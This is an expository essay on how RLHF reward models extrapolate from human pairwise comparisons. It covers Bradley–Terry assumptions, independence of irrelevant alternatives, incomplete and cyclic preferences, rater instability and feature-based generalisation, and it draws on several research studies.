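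Comparing replies to different prompts would determine the constants. Sun and colleagues also recommend such comparisons because the replies tend to differ more in quality, so raters make fewer mistakes. In their simulations, these comparisons produced better reward models, especially when replies to the same prompt were very similar. But the simulated rater was itself a reward model, which can score any reply, whereas Alice may not know whether good advice about nerves is better than a good explanation of a tax form.

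Within a single prompt, the Bradley–Terry fit has a unique, finite solution only if a chain of wins leads from every reply to every other, a condition Lester Ford published in 1957. In a chain of wins, raters have picked each reply over the next at least once. This is stricter than requiring chains of comparisons to link all the replies. Bob's 80% records meet the condition because B sometimes beats A and C sometimes beats B.

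If Bob picks A over B every time, no finite gap d between their scores fits best. The loss log(1 + e^(−d)) keeps falling as d grows, to 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10, so the fitted gap grows for as long as training continues. Developers can stop early or penalise large scores (regularisation), but then the penalty determines the size of the gap. Suppose Bob picks A ten times out of ten and the penalty is λd²/2. The best-fitting gap is 1.6 for λ = 1, 3.4 for λ = 0.1 and 5.2 for λ = 0.01. The predicted probability that he picks A next time is then 84%, 97% or 99.5%, respectively.

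RLHF data would almost always fail Ford's condition if every reply had its own score. Sun and colleagues observe that raters typically compare each reply only once, so N replies get N/2 comparisons. Each pair is then unconnected to the others, and one of its two replies has won its only comparison. Public chatbot leaderboards have far more comparisons per model. One that Sun and colleagues cite had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 language models.

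Reward models avoid this problem by computing all scores from shared features of the texts, which makes the fit a logistic regression on differences. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network of this kind recovers the true differences in score as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the true score varies smoothly with the text's embedding, and that raters seldom see pairs where the answer is nearly certain.

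### Near-identical replies

Because Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce assume Gumbel noise, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options is always the ratio of their strengths, whatever else is on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and we can test whether it holds.

Suppose Carol, a third rater, wants bluntness on half her evenings and sympathy on the other half. She picks A over B half the time, so the two have equal strengths. We then add B′, which is B with one word changed. B′ is as strong as B, so the model predicts that Carol will pick each of the three replies a third of the time. But she still wants A on her blunt evenings, so she will pick A half the time and B and B′ a quarter of the time each. The prediction is wrong because the model treats the noise terms as independent, whereas B′ appeals to Carol more than usual whenever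 B does.

The same mistake can make predictions about pairs wrong. Let B-typo be reply B with a spelling mistake. Carol picks B over B-typo 99% of the time, because she notices the mistake and B-typo has no advantage to offset it. Since A and B are equally strong, Bradley–Terry predicts that she will also pick A over B-typo 99% of the time. But on evenings when she wants B's sympathy, she would hardly give it up over a spelling mistake, so the true figure is barely above 50%. Thurstone's model makes the same error if the noise is independent and equally spread for every reply. The fitted gap between two replies reflects how reliably Carol chooses between them, even when the difference is trivial to her.

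Near-duplicates are common because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a language model's replies to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers in different wordings. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects training. In its basic example, 60% of people prefer one kind of response, 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between responses of the same kind. If people choose from two responses of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind, the popular ones split the majority's vote, so each gets 30% and the unpopular one gets 40%. The fitted scores then put the unpopular kind ahead by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If the same people choose between one response of each kind, the fitted scores put the popular kind ahead by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

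Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data of this sort, training can produce a language model that writes only the unpopular kind. The risk is higher for a model that already writes mostly the popular kind, because it fills the choice sets with popular responses that compete with each other. If it writes the popular kind 80% of the time and raters choose from four responses, their formula implies that training shifts the model toward the unpopular kind whenever fewer than about 66% of people prefer the popular kind.

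Xu and colleagues found the same effect with real language models. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more fully. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A small reward model trained on 800 pairs chose the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs, which is roughly the best possible when raters are this divided. Another, trained on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5 higher. The raters still chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three responses, so each was chosen only about 23% of the time, against 30% for the single GPT-3.5 response. The reported results are for one prompt and simulated raters, though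 Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results. Vote-splitting would affect human raters with the same tastes in the same way.

Xu and colleagues consider the flaw much less pronounced when raters compare pairs, as in standard RLHF. They suggest that developers could convert a choice among four responses into several pairs. This wouldn't have helped in their experiment if the raters named only a favourite. The brief response would beat all three fuller responses in 30% of the sets and lose only to the favourite in the other 70%, so on average it would win 0.9 of its 1.6 comparisons per set, or 56%. If the raters ranked all four, it would lose three comparisons in each of those other sets and win 30% overall, as it should.

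Some training methods go wrong even with pairs, because they use the language model's own probability for a response as its score. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of people prefer an idea that has ten wordings. When the other idea also has ten, the trained model expresses the popular idea 60% of the time. When the other idea has 100 wordings, this falls to 13%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour longer messages, because these usually have more possible wordings.

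### When the order is enough

For some purposes, only the order of the scores matters. If a developer has a language model write 500 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, any score that ranks the replies correctly leads to the same pick. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency, and argue that it makes Bradley–Terry optional. They assume only that raters are more likely to choose correctly when the true difference in score is larger, whatever the exact curve. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy this assumption, but Carol's reaction to typos does not.

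An alternative to Bradley–Terry is to train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single reply, whether that reply won or lost its comparison. The classifier's confidence in a win serves as the score. This depends on the opponents being a fair sample, since a bad reply can win against a worse one. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets and simulated raters who made mistakes in 5% to 38% of comparisons. They judged each reward model by the quality of the reply it scored highest out of 500. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Bradley–Terry often lost even though the simulated raters' mistakes followed exactly the logistic curve it assumes, so having the right noise model was evidently not enough to make it better at picking the best reply.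 The experiment did not test whether human mistakes follow such a curve.

Reinforcement learning does depend on the sizes. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training, as Halpern and colleagues give it, is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)),

where π_base(y) is the probability of reply y before training, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and β sets how strongly training follows the reward. If two replies start out equally likely and β is 1, a gap of 1 point makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 3 points makes it 20 times as likely. A constant added to every reply to a prompt cancels out. But if a rater's perfect record has produced an unlimited gap, the losing reply's probability goes to zero however small β is. Sun and colleagues cite a related warning from 2023, by Azar and colleagues, that methods without a separate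 reward model can overfit when people's choices are perfectly consistent.

The sizes of the scores also matter whenever training maximises an average score. Suppose one language model always writes replies that score 1, while another writes replies that score 0 and 1.5 equally often. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.75. Cubing all the scores leaves the ranking of replies unchanged, but gives the second model the higher average, 1.69 against 1.

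### Distributions instead of single scores

Some recent proposals seek better evidence about the size of the gap between scores. *ResponseRank*, for example, uses the strength of preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over a fixed scale of ratings, such as 1 to 5. The probability that a rater picks y over z is the chance that a rating drawn from y's distribution is higher than one drawn independently from z's. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the distributions are Gumbel curves of a fixed shape. Training still pushes chosen replies towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, but the fixed scale limits the gap between them. Optional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" tie parts of the scale to absolute quality, which comparisons alone can't do.

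Distributions can handle Carol's reaction to the typo in B. If A is rated 5 or 1 with equal probability, B always 3 and B-typo always 2, the model correctly predicts that she picks B over B-typo every time and A over either of them half the time. But it can't predict that she always picks A over a copy of A with a typo. A and the copy must each beat B about half the time, and their ratings are independent, so in about a quarter of cases the copy is rated above 3 while A is rated below 3. The model would therefore predict that Carol picks the copy at least a quarter of the time.

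On four reward-model benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter version of this model averaged 74.2, against 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The two start from different language models, so the noise assumption may explain little of the gap. DeepSeek's generative reward model, a 2025 design that writes a critique before giving a grade, averaged 69.9, also with 27 billion parameters. On the benchmark made up of human votes between chatbot answers, DeepSeek's Bradley–Terry model scored 68.3, the highest of any model in the comparison.

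## Whether a person has a complete and consistent ranking

When developers fit a score to Bob's choices, they assume three things about him. He ranks every pair of replies, if only as a tie (completeness). If he prefers A to B and B to C, he also prefers A to C (transitivity). Apart from random slips, he would give the same answers next week (stability). Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, argues that RLHF satisfies essentially none of the classical axioms that let a single score represent a person's preferences. The evidence against some of these assumptions is stronger than against others, and each failure distorts the extrapolated ranking differently.

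### Pairs without a ranking

Dan, a fourth rater, can't say whether the blunt reply A is better or worse than B-typo, the sympathetic reply with a spelling mistake, because he has no view about how much kindness makes up for a loss of frankness. He prefers B, the corrected version, to B-typo, so if A and B-typo were tied, he would have to prefer B to A. But he can't choose between A and B either. So A and B-typo are not tied, and since he prefers neither, his preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

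Dan might still have a ranking but be unsure what it is. If, for all he knows, A could be anywhere from 20 points better than B-typo to 20 points worse, correcting a typo worth one point won't make him confident which is better. The argument rules out a tie that Dan could recognise, but not a ranking he hasn't worked out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan, Carroll and colleagues think some gaps in people's rankings are real, because people hold values with no common measure. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete.

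The economist Robert Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought it inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. He showed that, under conditions close to the usual ones, options can still be scored so that whenever a person prefers y to z, y gets the higher number. But a higher number for y no longer implies that she prefers it, because the scores may also rank one option above another when she has no preference between them.

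Some argue that gaps are irrational. Suppose Dan has B, and someone offers him A in exchange. He has no preference, so he may accept. He may then trade A for B-typo, a worse version of what he had at the start. As Tan and colleagues recount, Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that Dan can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. He would then keep A. If this reply works, developers can't justify filling Dan's gaps by saying that he would fill them himself if he were rational.

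Most interfaces hide such gaps. If Dan must always choose, his answers may look much like Carol's. He might pick A over either version of B half the time, and B over B-typo 99% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these rates. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B 0.74 points above A and B-typo 0.74 points below A. It predicts that Dan picks B over A 68% of the time, although he has no preference between them, and B over B-typo only 81% of the time, rather than 99%.

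A tie option records some of this hesitation, but "about the same" can mean that two replies are equally good or that the rater can't compare them. Raters use the option often. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks were ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human raters of AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one saw a tie and the other didn't. A forced choice would turn all these ties into votes. Dropping them makes the raters look more decided than they are. For example, two groups who judged 209 pairs of replies for *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) agreed 77% of the time once ties were left out.

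Developers could separate ties from gaps by adding a "can't compare" button, or by asking again with one reply slightly improved, which should break a true tie. To represent the gaps, they could give each reply several scores, say for frankness, kindness and spelling, which is one option Tan and colleagues mention. If one reply ranks above another only when it is at least as good on every score and better on one, B beats B-typo while A and B stay unranked. But this leaves many pairs unranked. With five independent scores, one of two random replies would beat the other on all five only about 6% of the time.

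### Preferences that go round in a circle

Erin, another rater, cares about accuracy but ignores differences of less than 8 points on a 100-point scale. When the difference is smaller than that, she takes the shorter reply. She compares three replies:

| Reply | Accuracy | Words |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 100 |
| Y | 75 | 200 |
| Z | 80 | 300 |

X and Y differ by 5 points in accuracy, so she picks X, the shorter one. She picks Y over Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by 10 points, so she picks Z, the more accurate one. Her preferences form a cycle, and no score can represent them, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

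If Erin makes each comparison equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three replies the same score. The three gaps in score (X minus Y, Y minus Z and Z minus X) add up to zero, and because the logistic loss is convex, its total is lowest when every gap is zero. The fitted model then predicts a 50% chance for each choice, even though Erin picks the same reply from a given pair every time. The orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY would each get two of her three choices right.

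The error is worse if she has compared only X with Y and Y with Z. The data then contain no sign of a cycle. Transitivity implies that she prefers X to Z, and a fitted score will predict this with high confidence, but she would pick Z.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules like Erin's in 1969 and found people who followed them when choosing between gambles, though he had selected participants who showed the tendency in a preliminary test. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that such data usually also fit a person whose ranking changes from moment to moment but never contains a cycle. It is hard to tell how often raters' preferences among language-model replies form cycles, because detecting one takes three comparisons among the same three replies, and raters typically compare each reply only once.

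### Models that compare without scoring

A developer who expects cycles can train a model that reads both replies together and outputs the probability that a rater picks the first. The only constraint is that the probabilities for y over z and z over y add up to 1. Munos, Valko and colleagues used one in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Such a model can represent Erin's cycle with all three probabilities close to 1. It can also reproduce all three of Dan's figures, though it still treats his gap between A and B like a tie.

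The general preference model, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a more economical design. It gives each reply a list of numbers instead of one score and computes the preference from the two lists. In the simplest version, each reply is an arrow in a plane, (y₁, y₂), and the probability of choosing y over z is

σ(y₁z₂ − y₂z₁).

If X, Y and Z are arrows of length 2 that point in directions 120 degrees apart, the expression in brackets is 3.46 for X against Y, for Y against Z and for Z against X. The model then gives each of Erin's choices a probability of 97%.

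Without a score, training needs a goal other than maximising the average reward. One alternative is Nash learning, which Halpern and colleagues describe as optimising directly against pairwise preferences. It looks for a language model whose replies raters prefer at least half the time to those of any other model. If Erin is the only rater, a model that always writes X, Y or Z loses to a model that always writes one of the other two, because she prefers Z to X, Y to Z and X to Y. A model that writes each reply a third of the time is preferred half the time against any other model. Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery.

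Models that compare replies in pairs, without scoring each one, may not produce a consistent ranking. With scores, a developer can find the best of 500 replies by computing 500 scores and taking the highest. With a pairwise model, there may be no best reply, and checking every pair takes 124,750 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 499, but the winner can depend on how the replies are paired. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the reply that sits out the first round always wins.

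Pairwise models that allow cycles also give up much of what makes extrapolation from few comparisons possible. If Erin chooses X over Y and Y over Z, her choices imply that she prefers X to Z only if her preferences are transitive. For N replies, allowing any answer to each pair raises the VC dimension from N − 1 to N(N − 1)/2, or from 9 to 45 for ten replies. A pairwise model therefore has to rely even more on features that the replies share. Unless cycles are common, a model that gives each reply a single score may well predict better than one flexible enough to get the cycles right, even if it gets a few of them wrong.

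### Asking the same person again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions repeatedly over two weeks. For each question, participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of the two studies, the patients could differ in five features, including the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions. Six of the questions came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in shuffled order. The results cover the 52 participants who gave at least 300 answers.

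On three questions with an obvious answer, participants gave their own more frequent answer over 99% of the time. On three questions that divided them, the figure was 86% to 88%, where the minimum possible is 50%. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer. Participants changed their answers more often when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. They also took longer to give their less frequent answer, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause of the changes. Fixed scores plus noise would produce roughly this pattern.

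Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. For a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule, agreement between sessions was 88.6%. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated participant made no random errors, and such errors alone would also lower agreement.

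Judgements of chatbot replies may be less stable than this. Ten of the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 of their pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% (34 of 46) for pairs where they had first called one reply much better and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. In so small a sample, 59% is hard to distinguish from chance. The project then used only the strong preferences for its reward model.

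Instability of this size limits the measured accuracy of any reward model. If repeated answers are independent and we ignore ties, a rater who gives their more usual answer 80% of the time matches their own earlier answer in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Under these assumptions, 68% agreement means that even a perfect model of these raters could predict at most 80% of their individual answers. A reward model with 75% accuracy on such data would be close to the limit.

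In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated judgements in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In the second dataset, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 17% of ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. People can also use the scale differently from day to day, so these figures don't directly measure how often rankings changed.

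In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the page that asked for the explanation presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected response for qualities that only it had. This is good evidence that people's explanations can be unreliable, but weaker evidence that their choices are, since they saw only one response after the swap and never chose again. They may have forgotten the response they chose, or trusted the page.

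Some judgements are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But similarity is closer to a factual question than preference is.

Developers seldom ask the same person to judge a pair twice. They usually measure whether different raters agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In the samples they read, the researchers traced most disagreements to differences in taste, such as over length and format, or to unclear prompts. In one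 example, the two replies to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Differences in taste are a plausible explanation, but two raters with settled, opposite tastes can produce the same labels as two raters who each waver, and distinguishing these cases requires asking each rater the same question more than once.

### Whether extrapolation invents preferences

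Tan and colleagues have a more basic objection than incompleteness. They hold that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that a ranking alone leaves those reasons out. If Alice forms a preference between two replies only when she has to choose, she has none between replies she has never seen. A reward model scores those replies anyway, so it would assign her a ranking she doesn't have. Training can then make the higher-scoring reply more likely, even if the difference in score reflects no preference of hers.

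One reply is that a prediction can be right about a preference that doesn't exist yet, just as a forecast can be right about tomorrow's weather. If Alice constructs her preferences in a regular way, a model can learn the regularity, and researchers can check its predictions against her later choices. If she would choose by flipping a coin, the correct prediction is a 50% chance of each option. I think this answers the charge of invention as long as researchers claim only that the model predicts Alice's answer to a particular question. It doesn't show that one ranking underlies all her answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point to experiments in which people choose one option over another but give the other a higher rating. A model would then have to predict one ranking for choices and another for ratings.

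Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply, agreeing that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it. But they object that the same 25% of contrary answers could come from a person who weighs real considerations differently each time, has no opinion, or reacts to the order of the responses. Standard noise models don't distinguish these cases.

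In the harm ratings, such errors didn't appear to average out over many raters. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would produce better reward models.

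Tan and colleagues concede that in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, and a single score can then be adequate. They think RLHF mostly collects judgements of this kind, for example about how well a response follows instructions, but they doubt that the resulting scores carry over to other contexts or to what is good for a person overall. For contexts with real dilemmas, they suggest modelling how a person evaluates the options on each value, where she is willing to trade the values off, and which pairs of options she leaves unranked.

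### What the judgements are for

Whether it matters that a rater has no settled preference depends on why developers asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. In the role of extension, they apply the developers' own views to cases that the developers have no time to judge. As evidence, they help the developers find out something, either a fact or what a community thinks. With authority, they decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects. Each role implies a different standard for extrapolation:

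| Role | Coyne's example | Correct score for an unjudged reply | What to do if a rater wavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | The score the developers would give | Ask the developers |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose right? | The score that fits the facts | Ask someone who knows more |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? | A score that reflects how the community divides | Record it, since it is part of what the developers want to know |
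| Authority | Should the system say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | The score that fits what a representative group would decide | Let the group settle it by a fair procedure |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT in 2022 is one of Coyne's examples of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater whose ranking differed from theirs was of little use to them, even if that ranking was complete and perfectly stable. When developers use raters to learn about a community's views, the same filter would remove the information they are looking for.

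Extrapolation is hardest to justify when raters have authority. In the other roles, only accuracy matters, so a good enough prediction can replace a judgement. But a representative group's authority comes from who its members are, and a reward model that predicts their vote is not a member. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, and few people would accept a law because a model had predicted that the legislature would pass it.

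Coyne recommends splitting judgements into separate qualities, such as factual accuracy and style, and collecting each in the way that suits its role. This would help with Erin's cycle, since separate scores for accuracy and brevity would each rank X, Y and Z consistently. Someone would still have to decide how many extra words a point of accuracy is worth, and Coyne notes that this decision, too, could be made by the developers, on the basis of evidence, or by a representative group.

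## How a judgement about one text carries over to another

If a reply's score is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its brevity, the ratio of the two weights gives the number of extra words that a point of accuracy is worth. Developers can set that ratio by hand or estimate it from comparisons between replies. They can then apply it to any reply whose accuracy and length they can measure, including replies that nobody has compared.

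Reward models usually take their features from an embedding instead of a list that a person wrote. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the usual recipe: take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer, and use the numbers that the rest of the network computes for a prompt and response. If there are d of these numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, a linear model gives the response the score

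r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y).

The weights w are the same for every text, so each comparison is evidence about the scores of all texts at once.

### What two judgements settle

The individual numbers in an embedding rarely have an obvious meaning, so our example uses two features that we can count. The prompt comes from someone who has just failed a driving test, and we describe each reply by its number of practical tips and its number of sympathetic remarks. A reply with three tips and one sympathetic remark is (3, 1).

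Suppose that Bob answers without error. He prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (0, 1) to (0, 0). He has never compared (3, 1) with (1, 2), but his two judgements settle that pair. The difference between the replies is

(3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1) = 2 · (1, −1) + (0, 1).

The first pair he judged differed by (1, −1) and the second by (0, 1). Both differences raised the score, so any sum of them also raises it, and he must prefer (3, 1).

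The first judgement alone wouldn't have been enough, because it shows only that a tip has a higher weight than a sympathetic remark. That would also be true if Bob disliked both, with weights of −2 and −3, and he would then score (3, 1) at −9 and (1, 2) at −8. The second judgement rules this out by showing that sympathy has a positive weight.

In general, noise-free comparisons settle a pair exactly when the difference between its two replies is a non-negative combination of the observed differences, or the reverse of one. Otherwise, by Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, some weights that fit every judgement put one reply first and others put the other first. Bob's two judgements leave a pair open only if one reply has more tips, the other has more sympathetic remarks, and the lead in remarks is larger than the lead in tips. If the difference between two replies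 is equally likely to point in any direction, a quarter of pairs are left open. Transitivity alone would have added only that (1, 0) beats (0, 0).

### Features that never vary

If we add a third feature, the number of jokes, but the two replies in each comparison always have equally many, the weight on jokes could be 10 or −10 without changing the fit. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, however many we collected. The problem also arises when features vary only together. If every extra tip makes a reply 50 words longer, we can't tell from Bob's choices whether he likes tips or length.

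*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses this fact in a proof. If the compared pairs never differ in some direction, adding any multiple of that direction to the weights leaves the predicted probability for each compared pair unchanged. But if another pair does differ in that direction, a large enough multiple reverses its order.

Comparing responses to the same prompt does not determine the general level of scores for that prompt, because the prompt's features are the same for every response. This matters when developers use scores to select training examples across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses and checked their quality against separate ratings. In every run, reward models trained to match their average score for each prompt to the average rating selected better sets than models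 trained with shuffled averages or none. In one group of experiments, the model that was best at ranking responses to the same prompt selected a worse set than the model trained on the correct averages.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score from the scores given by six open reward models and two closed language-model judges. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but made the selected replies less helpful. The averages must have contained real information, which comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't have supplied. It may have come from pretraining or other training data.

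### Error bounds for noisy choices

When Bob's choices are noisy, each one is only evidence about the weights. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted weights under the Bradley–Terry model. Write vᵢ for the difference in features between the two replies in comparison i. The data's covariance is the d-by-d matrix

Σ = (1/n) · (v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + vₙvₙᵀ),

which is large in directions where the compared replies often differ and zero in directions where they never do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights ŵ that make the observed choices most probable satisfy

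‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- w* is the list of true weights, n the number of comparisons and C a constant.
- ‖e‖ is √(eᵀ(Σ + λI)e), where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0, it is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score gaps of the compared pairs.
- λ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation possible when Σ is zero in some direction. If the data vary in every direction, λ can be 0.
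- B is the largest length that the list of weights may have, and L is the largest length of any text's list of features.
- γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)) is the slope of the logistic curve at a score gap of LB. It is small when scores can lie far apart, because near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a gap.

Apart from the λ term, the error bound shrinks like √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound depends on the number of features the model uses, not on the number of possible texts. It is pessimistic, however, because it divides by γ, which makes it about 150 times larger if LB is 5.

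For a new pair with difference v, the error in the predicted score gap is at most this bound multiplied by

√( vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v ).

Suppose that 990 of Bob's 1,000 comparisons were between replies that differed by one tip, and the other 10 were between replies that differed by one sympathetic remark. This factor is then about ten times as large for a new pair that differs by one remark as for one that differs by one tip. If his choices were all close to even, the standard error would be about 0.63 for the weight on remarks and 0.06 for the weight on tips. For a pair that differs in a direction in which the data never varied, the bound stays at or above a constant multiple of B, the limit that the developers assumed before collecting any data.

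Zhu and colleagues extend the analysis to rankings of several replies. If the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, splitting each one into pairs still gives weights that converge to the true weights, but fitting the full rankings is more accurate in large samples.

### Similarity without fixed weights

A linear model carries a judgement over any distance. If Bob values tips more than sympathy in short replies, it predicts that he will still do so in a reply with thirty of each. Gaussian-process preference learning assumes only that similar texts have similar scores. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, trace the method to work by Chu and Ghahramani in 2005. It starts from a probability distribution over score functions, in which the scores of any finite set of texts follow a joint normal distribution. A function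 called the kernel determines how strongly the scores of two texts are correlated. One common choice, which *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) uses, is the squared exponential kernel

k = exp(−D²/(2ℓ²)),

where D is the distance between the texts' embeddings and ℓ, the length scale, sets how far similarity reaches.

Each comparison then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The method usually assumes normally distributed noise, as in Thurstone's model. The updated distribution has no simple formula, so early versions approximated it. Benavoli and Azzimonti cite newer methods that sample from it efficiently. For a text that nobody has judged, the method predicts a mean score and a variance. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) applies the method to driving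 styles. A person compares a few settings of the car's controller, and the model predicts how much they would like the others.

Suppose Bob, answering without error, picks one reply over another that is very different from it. We then show him a new pair in which the first reply resembles the one he picked and the second resembles the one he rejected, each at distance D. The probability that he picks the first is 1/2 + arcsin(k)/π:

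| Distance D | Correlation k | Predicted chance of the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.88 | 84% |
| 1 ℓ | 0.61 | 71% |
| 2 ℓ | 0.14 | 54% |
| 3 ℓ | 0.01 | 50% |

Beyond about three length scales, Bob's choice has no effect on the prediction. This is safer than extrapolating confidently, as a linear model does, but it means that a single judgement affects predictions only for similar texts. The linear model with normally distributed weights is also a Gaussian process, whose kernel multiplies the two texts' features and adds up the products. The kernel therefore determines how far a judgement's effect extends, and researchers usually fit settings such as ℓ to the same comparisons.

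### How many comparisons a ranking takes

Shared features can also greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. There are n! ways to rank n unrelated items, and each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so sorting them takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, or roughly n log₂ n. For 1,000 items, the minimum is about 8,500 comparisons, out of 499,500 possible pairs.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that items have known positions in a d-dimensional space and that a person prefers items closer to their ideal point in that space. Weighted sums are a special case of this model. When n is large compared with d, only about n^(2d)/(2^d · d!) rankings of n items are possible. For 1,000 items, this lowers the minimum number of comparisons needed to determine the ranking to about 37 in two dimensions and about 170 in ten. For 10^60 items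 in ten dimensions, the minimum is still only about 4,000.

Their algorithm adds the items one at a time in random order. It asks about a pair only if the earlier answers and the items' positions don't already determine the result. On average it needs a constant multiple of d log n questions, though some arrangements can require n − 1 even in two dimensions. A version that tolerates some wrong answers needs about d log² n questions and returns an approximately correct ranking. The algorithm has to visit every item, so nobody could run it on 10^60 replies. The saving also disappears when n is at most d + 1, as with a thousand replies that have 2,000-dimensional embeddings, because every ranking is then possible.

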